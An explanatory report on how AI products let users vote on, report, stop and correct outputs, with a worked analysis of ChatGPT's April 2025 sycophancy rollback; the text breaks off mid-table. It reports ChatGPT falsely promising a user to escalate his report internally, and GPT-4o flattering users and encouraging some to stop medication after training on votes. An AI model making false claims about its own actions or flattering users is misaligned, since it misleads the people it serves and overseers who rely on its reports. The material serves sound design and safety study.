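# Controls that let users report, stop and correct AI output: their design and what happens after they are used

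## What a user asks for when reporting or stopping an AI system

Many AI products let people object to what the system has produced or done, for example through a thumbs-down icon, a report form, a stop button or a request to reach a human. A person who uses one sends a risk signal, meaning that they deliberately tell the system, or the organisation operating it, that an output or action is wrong, harmful or dangerous. These controls can look much alike and sit side by side on a screen, but they have different effects, and some do almost nothing.

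A single objection can contain several requests, as an exchange in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* illustrates. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, asked a chatbot whether a surgical team could place an electrosurgical return electrode over the patient's shoulder blade. This electrode is the pad through which current leaves the body when a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with electricity. The chatbot said the placement was appropriate, but following that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns.

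Suppose a nurse gets that answer and knows it is wrong. She may only want to record her disapproval, or she may want someone at the company to review the answer. If the system is still writing, or has begun to fill in the theatre checklist based on its own advice, she wants it to stop. She probably also wants the right answer, since the patient still needs an electrode. And she may want to keep the next nurse from getting the same advice, which she cannot do from her own conversation.

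### Four families of control

The controls that could serve her fall into four families.

| Control | What the user asks for | Who or what has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Count this output as good or bad | The provider, usually later and in bulk |
| Report | Look at this item and decide what to do about it | A person or team with authority to decide |
| Stop | Do nothing further | The system or the software around it, at once |
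| Correct | Replace the output or repair its effects | The system or the user, within the task |

A user who only clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives no reason and requests no reply. These votes are useful in aggregate, because many of them together can show a pattern that no single vote does. A provider might learn a good deal from four hundred thumbs-downs on answers about electrodes, but it would learn almost nothing from one on the electrode answer.

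A user who reports a particular item is asking someone to examine it. She opens the report form through an entry point, which is a visible icon, link or menu item, and often picks a preset, which is a ready-made reason such as "offensive or biased". A request to reach a human is similar, but the user wants the person immediately. Some reports are also notices, which have legal effect and require the recipient to decide on the item. How other reports are handled depends on the provider's own policy.

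Stopping a chatbot cuts off its text, but a dangerous sentence may already be on the screen. Stopping matters much more when the system is an agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending email or running commands. A halt prevents the system from starting any new action. An interrupt is broader and lets the user break into work in progress to stop, redirect or correct it. In a takeover, the user takes direct control of the task. It also matters where the stop takes effect. A model runs inside a harness, ordinary software that carries out the model's actions and can refuse to run them. A typed "stop" works only if the model reads the message and acts on it, but the harness can block the next action whatever the model writes.

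Stopping an AI system does not undo what it has already done. If an agent has deleted forty emails, stopping it prevents further deletions, but recovering those forty requires a rollback, which reverses effects that have already happened. Rollback is a form of correction, as are editing a draft and asking for a better answer. Correction is often the quickest remedy for the user, but a nurse who gets a chatbot to correct a wrong electrode site has not necessarily reported the error to anyone.

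Providers also look for problems themselves, using software that scans conversations or posts. This software can catch a false answer even when the user believes it, but it can miss what only the user knows, such as that a patient is on the operating table. Social media companies had earlier faced the same choice between relying on users' reports and also looking for problems themselves. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) compared the reporting tools of social media sites. At the time, YouTube and Twitter reviewed content only after users reported it, while Facebook also searched for offensive content itself.

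An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse an action before the system takes it. Coding agents, for example, show one before running some commands. Refusing may prevent harm, but the designer decides when the user can refuse. By contrast, a user can send a risk signal without being prompted, including about something nobody thought to ask her about.

### From noticing to reply

Whatever kind of signal a user sends, it has to go through several steps to change anything, and any of them can fail. The user notices a problem, finds the control and says what is wrong. The provider, or its software, then receives the signal, sorts it, acts on it and replies to the user. A vote or a stop shortens some of these steps, while a report needs all of them.

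Noticing AI mistakes may be harder than people's general attitudes to AI suggest. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three quarters said they check the output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. These habits are self-reported, and people who check only some of the time can still miss errors, especially when an answer sounds expert and the reader doesn't know the subject well. The respondents disliked general warnings that AI can be wrong. They responded better to messages that told them to check results and give feedback, which at least give people something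 to do.

A user who notices the error may then find nowhere to report it. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. Eight had no feedback control, and in others the entry point was hard to find. If the nurse does find a form, its preset options may be too general. If they are only "inaccurate" and "unhelpful", she picks "inaccurate", and without a text box her warning about burns looks the same as a complaint about the wrong release date for a film.

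A report can fail to reach the company without the user knowing. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes a user, Allan Brooks, who wanted OpenAI to fix ChatGPT's behaviour for other people and told the chatbot that someone needed to report it to the company. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", meaning that it would pass the report to a person or team with more authority to act. Brooks had no other confirmation that this would happen, and Adler calls this promise and several others false.

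Reports that do arrive need triage, which means sorting them by urgency and sending each to whoever can deal with it. Much of this depends on the preset. Crawford and Gillespie describe how YouTube's reviewers looked immediately at anything users had reported as sexual content involving minors, and might review graphic nudity before drug abuse. A badly chosen preset can therefore delay a report as well as obscure its meaning. The electrode report, filed under "inaccurate", may wait behind thousands of trivial ones.

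Someone then has to act on the report. A moderator who agrees with a complaint about a social media post can remove the post. But the electrode answer exists in one conversation, and deleting it protects no one else. To protect the next nurse, the provider has to change the model, its instructions or the filters around it. A support agent who agrees with the report may be unable to change any of these.

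The reply is the easiest step to leave out, because the provider can act without it. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag social media posts, treats it as a problem in its own right that users get few cues about what happens after they flag something. The problem is avoidable. Crawford and Gillespie found that Facebook already had a "support dashboard" where users could see what they had reported, when, and how far the review had got. In their informal tests, Facebook replied within 24 hours and briefly explained why it had or hadn't acted.

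Providers cannot tell many of these failures apart, because a signal that never reaches them leaves no record. Crawford and Gillespie make this point about people who see a post and do not flag it. Some approve of the post and some are indifferent. Others are offended but do not bother to flag it, do not know the flag is meant for them, or doubt that it would make any difference. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that an output did no harm.

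### The andon cord

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker can report a problem, get help and stop the line in under a minute. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the procedure from the company's 1992 booklet on its production system. A worker who notices an abnormality pulls an overhead rope or pushes a button. A numbered lamp lights up on a large signboard, the andon, and the supervisor hurries to that station to help. Meanwhile, the line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", the point at which one complete job ends, and stops there.

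Pulling the cord alerts the team leader, who has a period of time to address the issue, and the line stops if the problem remains. Toyota UK gave this explanation after a reader questioned the main text of its *Andon*, which describes the cord as people often do, as a switch that automatically halts production. Another Lean Blog (2026) post, which draws on Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, puts the window at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. The leader and the worker fix most problems in that time, and the leader then pulls the cord again so that the line never stops.

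Signalling and stopping are thus separate steps, and signalling takes little effort. The worker only has to judge whether a crooked bolt deserves a second look, not whether it justifies halting a factory. If nobody comes, the line stops. A chatbot, by contrast, usually goes on answering other people's questions while a report waits in a queue, including the question about the electrode.

A thirty-second delay suits a car moving slowly past a workstation, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so a user may need the halt first and the help afterwards. Stopping at a fixed position still makes some sense for an agent. One reason Toyota lets the line run on is to keep the workstations in step when it stops, and an agent that halts halfway through moving a set of files can also leave a mess.

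Giving workers a cord to signal a problem does not guarantee that they will pull it. According to Lean Blog, a worker who pulls it gets a lit lamp showing the station's number and a visit from the supervisor, while a worker who keeps quiet still goes home at the same time. The supervisor's response, especially to a false alarm, decides whether the worker will pull the cord again. This is a management consultant's judgement, not a measurement, but it gives a reason to care about how reports are answered. A chatbot user doesn't face an awkward visit, but reporting still takes effort, and getting no reply gives her little reason to do it again.

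### Origins in social media and interface design

The report link on an AI product descends from the flag on social media, which Crawford and Gillespie called "a thin form of communication". On the video service Vine, users could report a post but couldn't give a reason or withdraw the report. Flickr let users report that an image had the wrong rating, but not that it should be removed. YouTube offered the most detail, with menus, sub-menus, a time code and a 500-character text box. Even there, users had little room to say how serious the problem was or to dispute the rule itself, and there was no flag for "troubling, but worth keeping".

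They also suspected that this thinness suited the platforms. Because a flag can mean many things, a platform can cite its community's wishes when it removes a post and explain the flags away when it prefers to keep one. Users exploited the ambiguity too. In 2007 a group of bloggers began a campaign called Operation Smackdown, giving supporters step-by-step instructions for flagging chosen YouTube videos as promoting terrorism. Many flags on a video could therefore reflect an organised campaign as much as offence. The maker of a chatbot is in a different position from these platforms, because it judges complaints about its own product rather than disputes between its users.

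The background to stopping and correcting lies more in interface design. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a project led from Microsoft, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18 and had 49 practitioners look for each of them in 20 popular products. Four of the 18 directly concern a user's objections: designers should make it easy to dismiss or ignore unwanted services, make it easy to "edit, refine, or recover" when the system is wrong, let users give feedback on their preferences during regular use, and provide global controls over what the system monitors and how it behaves. The practitioners found global controls relevant but often missing.

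The list dates from a time when most such systems made suggestions. One participant's example of easy dismissal was a panel of shopping recommendations that a customer could scroll past. An agent, however, keeps working when its user ignores it. None of the 18 guidelines covers telling the provider that an output is dangerous. An early draft included "fallback to a human where appropriate", but the team found few instances of it in the 13 products and features they first examined, and merged it into a guideline on what a system should do when it is unsure of the user's goals. Microsoft has since expanded the guidelines into a library of design patterns, with examples from its Copilot assistants. The correction patterns include "Undo automated actions", and the feedback patterns include encouraging explicit comments on individual outputs.

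## Thumbs, report links and forms in 40 AI products

Designers who follow the advice to encourage comments on individual outputs still have to choose an icon, decide where to put it, write the list of reasons and settle what the user sees after pressing Send. Frik and colleagues, who work at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and eBay, found little published guidance on these choices. Their October 2026 study examines each of them.

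### How the study worked

The researchers inspected 40 AI products as they were around March 2025. These included chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, shopping assistants such as Amazon's Rufus, and AI features inside other services, such as WhatsApp's sticker generator. Eight products had no feedback control, including the Tripadvisor and Yelp assistants and one of eBay's tools. For the other 32, the researchers recorded 16 aspects of the design, from the icon to the thank-you message. They picked products for popularity and variety, so eight in 40 is not an estimate for the whole industry.

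Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, product managers, engineers and legal and privacy staff, rated the feedback tools of 12 products. Each employee watched recordings of three tools in use and scored them on 11 heuristics (rules of thumb for usable design), including whether the entry point is obvious and whether the form invites reports of bias and harm. Each product had about six raters. Neither the chatbots nor the shopping features scored higher than the other.

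Finally, 13 eBay buyers and sellers tried a clickable mock-up of a new feedback form in one-hour video interviews. Each watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined that it had gone wrong in one of ten ways, and thought aloud while showing how they would tell eBay about the problem.

The study had 13 participants and ten scenarios, so only one or two people started with each scenario, though some tried a second when time allowed. The findings about serious harm therefore come from only a few people. All 13 participants were American eBay users aged 36 to 70, and five used eBay's AI features less than once a year. They were told to report something, so the interviews show whether a willing person can find and understand the controls, but not how many people would bother. The form was a mock-up, so nobody at eBay had to act on a report.

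eBay had a large part in the work. It funded the study, employed two of the four authors and supplied all the raters. It also edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, and it plans to use a version of the form. The Berkeley researchers planned, ran and analysed the user interviews themselves, and told participants so. That makes flattery less likely, but it doesn't change the setting. A misleading product description is a much smaller problem than an electrode in the wrong place, and people may look for different controls when someone could get hurt.

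### Finding the entry point

Participants knew the thumbs icons well and readily used them on unhelpful or irrelevant answers. They mostly disliked the alternatives. A plain text link was easier to miss and did not allow a quick vote, and one participant said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray".

All participants noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons when they were below the output. Participants took longer to understand icons above the output, because they read the screen from top to bottom, and some missed icons placed over an image. Several live products showed the icons only when the user hovered over the answer, or pressed and held it on a phone. Some had a feedback control on the web but not in the mobile version.

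Even people who found the icon disagreed about whether they were judging the text on the screen or the whole feature. Answers with several parts made this worse. If the nurse's chatbot gives six pieces of advice about electrodes and only one is dangerous, the provider can't tell from a thumbs-down which one it was. Frik and colleagues suggest separate, labelled thumbs for the parts of a complex output, though the eBay raters thought these might confuse users too.

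A bold text label made the icons easier to notice, and many participants understood from "Give feedback" that a form would follow the vote. Many products had no label, or a vague one such as "Report" or "How'd we do?". The researchers also warn against "Like" and "Dislike", or "Helpful" and "Not helpful", because these may lead users to give feedback about taste and usefulness rather than harm.

### Filling in and sending the form

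Most participants liked having preset reasons to choose from, partly because they assumed these would help a report reach the right people. They found a list of eight manageable. Some presets in live products were puzzling, including "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", and the raters struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Short labels worked best. Nearly everyone preferred "Technical problem" to "There was a technical problem".

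The mock-up let users choose several presets, but most participants did not realise they could choose more than one. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend adding "Choose all that apply". Some live forms accept only one reason, so a user reporting a dangerous answer has to choose between "inaccurate" and "harmful" when usually both apply. Others send the report as soon as the user clicks a reason, before she can add anything.

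Some participants read the question above the text box, "Do you have any other feedback?", as asking only for problems missing from the list. Someone who had already picked "inaccurate" might then leave the box empty instead of adding useful detail. The researchers suggest asking for "additional comments" and making the box bigger, because a box two or three rows high looks meant for a short remark. They advise against offering a screenshot tool unless a team really needs one. Participants thought it could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't use it.

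They also advise making everything except the thumb optional, because users who think they have to explain themselves may close the form without sending it. One participant objected that people who see "optional" will think they are "off the hook". This advice seems right for ordinary complaints, but a report warning about burns needs a comment.

All participants understood a filled-in thumb to mean that their feedback had gone through, but they disagreed about what a second click would do. Some live products gave no lasting sign that they had received feedback. The recommended design allows one submission per output, then locks the thumbs and shows a short thank-you message. The mock-up's message included an "Unsend" link for six seconds. Many participants overlooked it, though several could imagine wanting it after writing something in anger.

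Most of the products the team examined did not explain what data went with the feedback, who would see it or how the company would use it. Where a privacy notice existed, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked a thumb, and in some cases the product had already sent the vote. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, sends Microsoft the choice of thumb at once and everything else when the user presses Submit. Most participants in the eBay interviews were not very worried about sending their user ID. Some preferred to include it so that eBay could contact them, while a few doubted that a switch to leave it out would work.

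### When the problem is serious

The thumbs worked less well for serious problems. Some participants who had to report a potentially harmful answer or a technical fault skipped the thumbs at first, especially if they thought these were only for voting. They looked in menus for a way to report the problem or reach customer support. Others expected, or at least wanted, to tell the chatbot itself, because they thought this would allow more back and forth. Allan Brooks reported a problem to ChatGPT this way and received a false promise in reply.

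One possible remedy is a flag beside the thumbs, which Microsoft has tried. In late 2024, its *How can Copilot help you?* directed people with concerns about harmful content to a flag icon below each response. When Frik and colleagues added a flag to their mock-up, some participants could not tell how it differed from a thumbs-down.

Users who did open a form might not find a reason that matched their complaint. The forms with presets always covered problems such as accuracy and relevance, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some forms put these reasons in a second-level menu, and others accepted such reports only through a different path. A user who sees no preset for harm may conclude that the company doesn't want reports about it.

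The wording of the presets also caused problems. Participants took "unsafe" to refer mainly to physical danger and did not think of harassment or bullying. Those who chose "Harmful or unsafe" or "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". The researchers therefore recommend replacing the three presets with two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". They would also combine the legal and privacy presets into "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", because participants doubted that they could judge whether something broke the law. The word "Potential" is meant to reassure them that they don't have to make that judgment.

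Merging presets makes choosing easier but triage harder. "Inappropriate or harmful" could describe a crude joke or an instruction that would burn a patient, so someone has to read the comments to tell them apart. The researchers suggest moving frequently used presets to the top of the list, which would put harm-related presets near the bottom if people rarely report harm. They insist on keeping these presets even if they are rarely used, and their final guidelines allow ordering by severity instead, which suits serious reports better.

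### One harmful answer in the recommended design

If the chatbot that gave the nurse the wrong electrode site used the recommended design, she would see two high-contrast thumbs directly below the answer, under the words "Share feedback". A three-dot menu nearby would contain "Report a problem", marked with a flag, for faults, harmful content and legal concerns. She could use this option if a thumbs-down seemed inadequate for reporting a burn risk.

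Suppose she clicks the thumbs-down. A form opens with the name of the feature she is commenting on and an optional comment box. She selects the preset for inaccurate answers and "Inappropriate or harmful", then writes that a pad over the shoulder blade can burn the patient and that other theatre staff may be getting the same advice. A short privacy notice beside the Send button links to a page explaining who can see her report and what data is sent with it.

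When a user presses Send, the thumb icon fills in and a thank-you message appears. The user can take the report back for the next few seconds. The message should reassure the user that the company takes feedback seriously, but should not promise a personal reply. If feasible, it should also link to customer support or a separate reporting route.

If she is in a hurry and sends the thumbs-down without a comment, the thumbs will no longer respond when she thinks of the other theatre staff a minute later. She has to find "Report a problem" to add her warning. If she also wants to know where the pad should go, only the support link might connect her to a person, and an ordinary support agent is unlikely to know. The researchers' recommendations cover the form and the messages around it, but set no deadline for anyone to read her report.

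### One path or two

With a single reporting path, users don't have to classify a problem before they report it. Frik and colleagues found menus that offered both "Send Feedback" and "Report Violation", so users had to work out which one they needed. Paths for legal complaints usually took more steps and included far too much text. A nurse who picks the wrong path may give up halfway, or her report may go to a team that handles copyright.

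But a single feedback path built around thumbs looks like the wrong place for a serious warning, as some participants' behaviour showed. It also mixes such warnings with many complaints about tone and relevance. A separate path could give the company a smaller set of reports to read quickly, though the proposed "Report a problem" would only partly solve this, since it also accepts reports of software faults.

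The researchers recommend overlapping paths. The thumbs form includes presets for harm, and "Report a problem" also accepts harmful content, so the nurse can use either one. The evidence for the second path comes from very few people, but an extra menu item is a small addition. The company has to combine reports from both paths and sort them by the same standard, or it could take longer to review a warning sent through the thumbs form.

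### What the main chatbots offer

ChatGPT and Gemini both let users report harm through the thumbs-down button. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's instructions from July 2026, the user taps the thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". ChatGPT also has a separate web form. In Gemini, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the user signs in, clicks "Bad response" and can then choose "Offensive / Unsafe" and add a comment. Gemini also has a "Report a problem" link at the bottom of a help panel, but it is meant for general faults. Users start legal complaints from another menu under the answer.

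The place to report bad output can vary even within one company. In Gemini for its office software, Google uses the thumbs for general feedback and a "Report" item in the "More" menu for unsafe answers. In Flow, Google's video tool, users hover over a clip, open "More" and choose "Flag output", according to Google's *Report a problem or send general feedback*. Someone who has learned to report a bad answer in one Google product may look in the wrong place in another.

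Anthropic gives Claude users different reporting instructions in different places. Its *Usage Policy*, as of November 2026, invites them to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email or with the thumbs-down button. The help article *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, which a worried user would probably find first, doesn't mention the thumbs buttons. It tells users to email safety issues with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and links to a form for content that breaks the law or Anthropic's policies. An earlier article, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, told users to click the thumbs-down button below the response. Users who follow the current article may therefore do more work than they need to.

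Mistral AI, the French company behind the chatbot Le Chat, has a form that requires the full web address of the content (such as a link to the conversation), a category and a description. The address lets the reviewer find the exact item, but filling in the form takes much more effort than a click.

People who use these products at work may have fewer options. A hospital's IT administrator can remove the thumbs from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and can delete staff feedback or read it with names attached. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that the owner of a business account can also switch off Claude's thumbs. In Gemini, users with school accounts and some work accounts cannot add comments to a vote. Employers may reasonably worry that feedback will carry confidential text outside the organisation, but if they turn off feedback to the provider, staff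 need another way to report problems internally.

Neither OpenAI nor Google promises a reply in these instructions. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes a small test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group. Microsoft does let Copilot users look up the feedback they have sent, unless their employer blocks the portal.

Clicking a thumb can also send more than the user intends. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may train its models on it. Google also collects the associated conversation, has trained staff review it, and keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. If the nurse typed details about her patient earlier in the chat, they are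 sent with her complaint about the electrode. Removing her identity protects her privacy but probably makes it harder to answer her, so email may be better if she wants a reply.

### Why the feedback itself is often poor

A user who has found the control still has to explain what is wrong. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues at Adobe and Johns Hopkins University asked why people explain problems so badly to chatbots when they do it well enough with coworkers. They studied feedback typed into the conversation to improve the next answer, which is closer to correction than to reporting. Fewer than 4% of the 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in a collection they cite contained feedback, and much of it was as terse as "wrong".

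They interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex work. They analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which are to be relevant, truthful and clear, and to say neither too much nor too little. They found that the chatbot and the user often broke the same maxim, and that each made it harder for the other to recover. From this they derived four barriers to good feedback.

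The common ground barrier arises when the chatbot loses track of the goal and the user gives up or starts again, losing the shared context. The verifiability barrier arises when the chatbot makes claims that are hard to check, so the user skips the checking; one participant called it "more of a gut check". The communication barrier arises when the chatbot doesn't ask what the user means and the user can't put the problem into words. The informativeness barrier arises when the chatbot does too much or too little and the user types only "try again". Some of the less experienced participants did not know that they could give feedback at all.

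In a second study, 20 people each completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, a similar chatbot with added features. FeedbackGPT users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or use shortcuts for common requests. They could ask the chatbot how it had interpreted their feedback, and get advice on a message before sending it. They could also open a "huddle", in which the same model asked short questions to help turn a vague complaint into a specific one. The researchers then coded the feedback in each message.

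| Users' feedback | With ChatGPT | With FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Messages tied to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Messages with specific, usable instructions | 66% | 91% |
| Messages that were clearly expressed | 78% | 85% |
| Average length | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The gains in relevance and specificity are large, given that only the interface changed. Clarity did not differ by a statistically significant amount, although participants felt that FeedbackGPT helped them express themselves. They rated their productivity and the finished text about the same with both systems, and nine of the 20 felt that they were still responsible for giving the right feedback. The extra length is harder to interpret because FeedbackGPT added highlighted passages to the user's message, so the user may not have written all of the extra text.

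The experiment is also weaker evidence about the four barriers than about the combined supports. The chatbot's answers raised verifiability problems in about half of the turns with either system, but each of the other three barriers appeared in fewer than 6% of turns. Participants used all the supports together, so the experiment can't show which ones helped. The participants came mostly from technology companies and universities, and they were polishing texts such as a fellowship application rather than warning anyone about a danger.

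Highlighting is probably the easiest of these supports to adapt to a report form. The nurse could mark only the words about the shoulder blade to show what her thumbs-down refers to. The huddle might suit people who would rather tell the chatbot than fill in a form, as long as the software files the report at the end. Sharma and colleagues also see comments on marked passages as better training material than thumbs, which give only a coarse rating of the whole answer.

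## Votes that became training data: ChatGPT's April 2025 update

A provider can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to train its model to write answers that get a thumbs-up. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had begun to flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy.

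OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Complaints soon spread on social media. Some users just found the new version annoying, but others posted more worrying examples. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed that the earth is flat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the model had become "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*.

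According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI spent that weekend watching usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but did not say which of them revealed the problem. Dai and colleagues credit the public posts, because enough people complained about the same thing for OpenAI to notice. They add that sycophancy was unusually likely to be noticed this way because it affected almost everyone and the screenshots were funny or alarming. A fault that gives a few nurses the wrong electrode site would probably attract much less attention.

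### How a vote becomes a reward

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many prompts, software scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

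A simple formula shows what such an addition can do:

R = r + w·v

Here R is the total reward for an answer, r is the reward the company already used, v is the predicted vote and w is the weight given to that vote. The vote must be predicted because the model writes new answers during training that no user has seen. Companies commonly make such predictions with a second model trained on people's past preferences. OpenAI has not published its formula or weights, so the numbers below are invented.

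Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer points out the flaw and scores 0.8 on r but only 0.3 on v, the predicted vote. A flattering answer praises the plan and scores 0.6 on r and 0.8 on v.

| Weight of the vote (w) | Total for the candid answer | Total for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
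| 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

The flattering answer loses 0.2 on the existing reward and gains 0.5 × w from the vote. Training therefore favours it once w exceeds 0.4, even though the existing reward still favours the candid answer. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

The threshold of 0.4 is the gap in r divided by the gap in v, so it differs from one question to another. If the existing reward for two answers differs by only 0.05, a weight just above 0.1 is enough to favour flattery. A company could choose a weight that looks safe for medical questions and still teach the model to praise bad poems. The model may then also flatter users who ask medical questions.

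The formula also suggests how changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. The update included changes to memory, fresher data and the new reward, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each had looked beneficial on its own. In the example, the candid answer still scores higher at a weight of 0.3. But if another change narrows the gap in r from 0.2 to 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.2 and the flattering answer scores higher at the same weight. OpenAI was unsure how much the other changes mattered. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

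It is also unclear how new the use of votes was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter notice published when the company withdrew the update, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of the ways it teaches its models, and said that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Only the longer account, published on 2 May, described the votes as an additional reward signal. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the notice "relatively thin" and compared the later account to a good report on a service outage.

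### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their responses with those of other users. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had therefore trained the model to earn approval and then treated approval as evidence that the model was better. If people like being flattered, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

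Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try models early. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would revise how it uses feedback, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The commitment to block releases is probably the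 most useful, because it prevents a high approval rate from overriding a specific concern.

### Approval from people who may be misled

Votes are a weak signal of risk even when a company weights them sensibly, partly because they don't separate whether a user liked an answer from whether it was safe. A user may click thumbs-down because an answer is dangerous, or because it is correct but unwelcome. Users may also click thumbs-up because they like the friendly tone of an answer they never checked.

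The people who vote may also differ from those who don't. A company that trains on votes learns most from the users most willing to vote, and averaging their votes can hide disagreement among them. Frik and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries in which average scores hid the preferences of minority groups.

A harder problem is that users may approve of conversations that mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, looked for this in conversations with Claude. It studied "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to leave a user with false beliefs or value judgments that are not really their own, or to lead them to act against their values. Examples include a chatbot that confirms a user's belief that colleagues are spying on them and one that writes every message in a user's romantic relationship.

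The researchers first used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in some areas, reaching about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

To study approval, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up votes in conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm to the share in the whole sample. The thumbs-up share was above average for all three kinds of harm, and this held across subjects.

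Approval varied more when there were signs of actual harm. Users still approved more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but much less often than average when they had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. The researchers attribute the difference to whether users recognized the harm. Users in the low-approval groups often expressed regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", while those who had adopted a false belief usually went on believing it.

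The votes applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, so these results do not show that users prefer harmful answers to safe ones. The sample covers only Claude users who chose to vote, and the classifier sometimes made mistakes. Still, approval should have been lower if people readily noticed and disliked this kind of harm, and a nurse who believes the chatbot's advice about the electrode has no reason to click thumbs-down.

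The same researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Preference models supply a reward during training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest neither reduced the rate of disempowering answers nor raised it much. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy. But if an existing reward really is neutral about disempowerment, the gap in r is close to zero, and even a small weight on votes could favour the harmful answer.

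### When a vote does too little

YouTube has faced the opposite complaint. Users who click "dislike" or "not interested" often expect to see fewer videos of that kind, but in 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that these buttons had little effect.

Mozilla recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each person to a group. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the user's watch history, depending on the group. In a control group, the button sent nothing, and another group never saw it. The data ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and covered 22,722 people, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

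Research assistants then judged about 44,000 pairs of videos, each made up of a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, Mozilla counted the later one as a bad recommendation. Among the high-risk pairs they assessed, the rate of bad recommendations was 39% in the control group and 35% after a dislike or a "not interested", according to Tubefilter (2022), an online video news site. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the reduction for each button, and a later study by Liu, Wu and Resnick is a useful comparison.

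| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Reduction in an unwanted topic on the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
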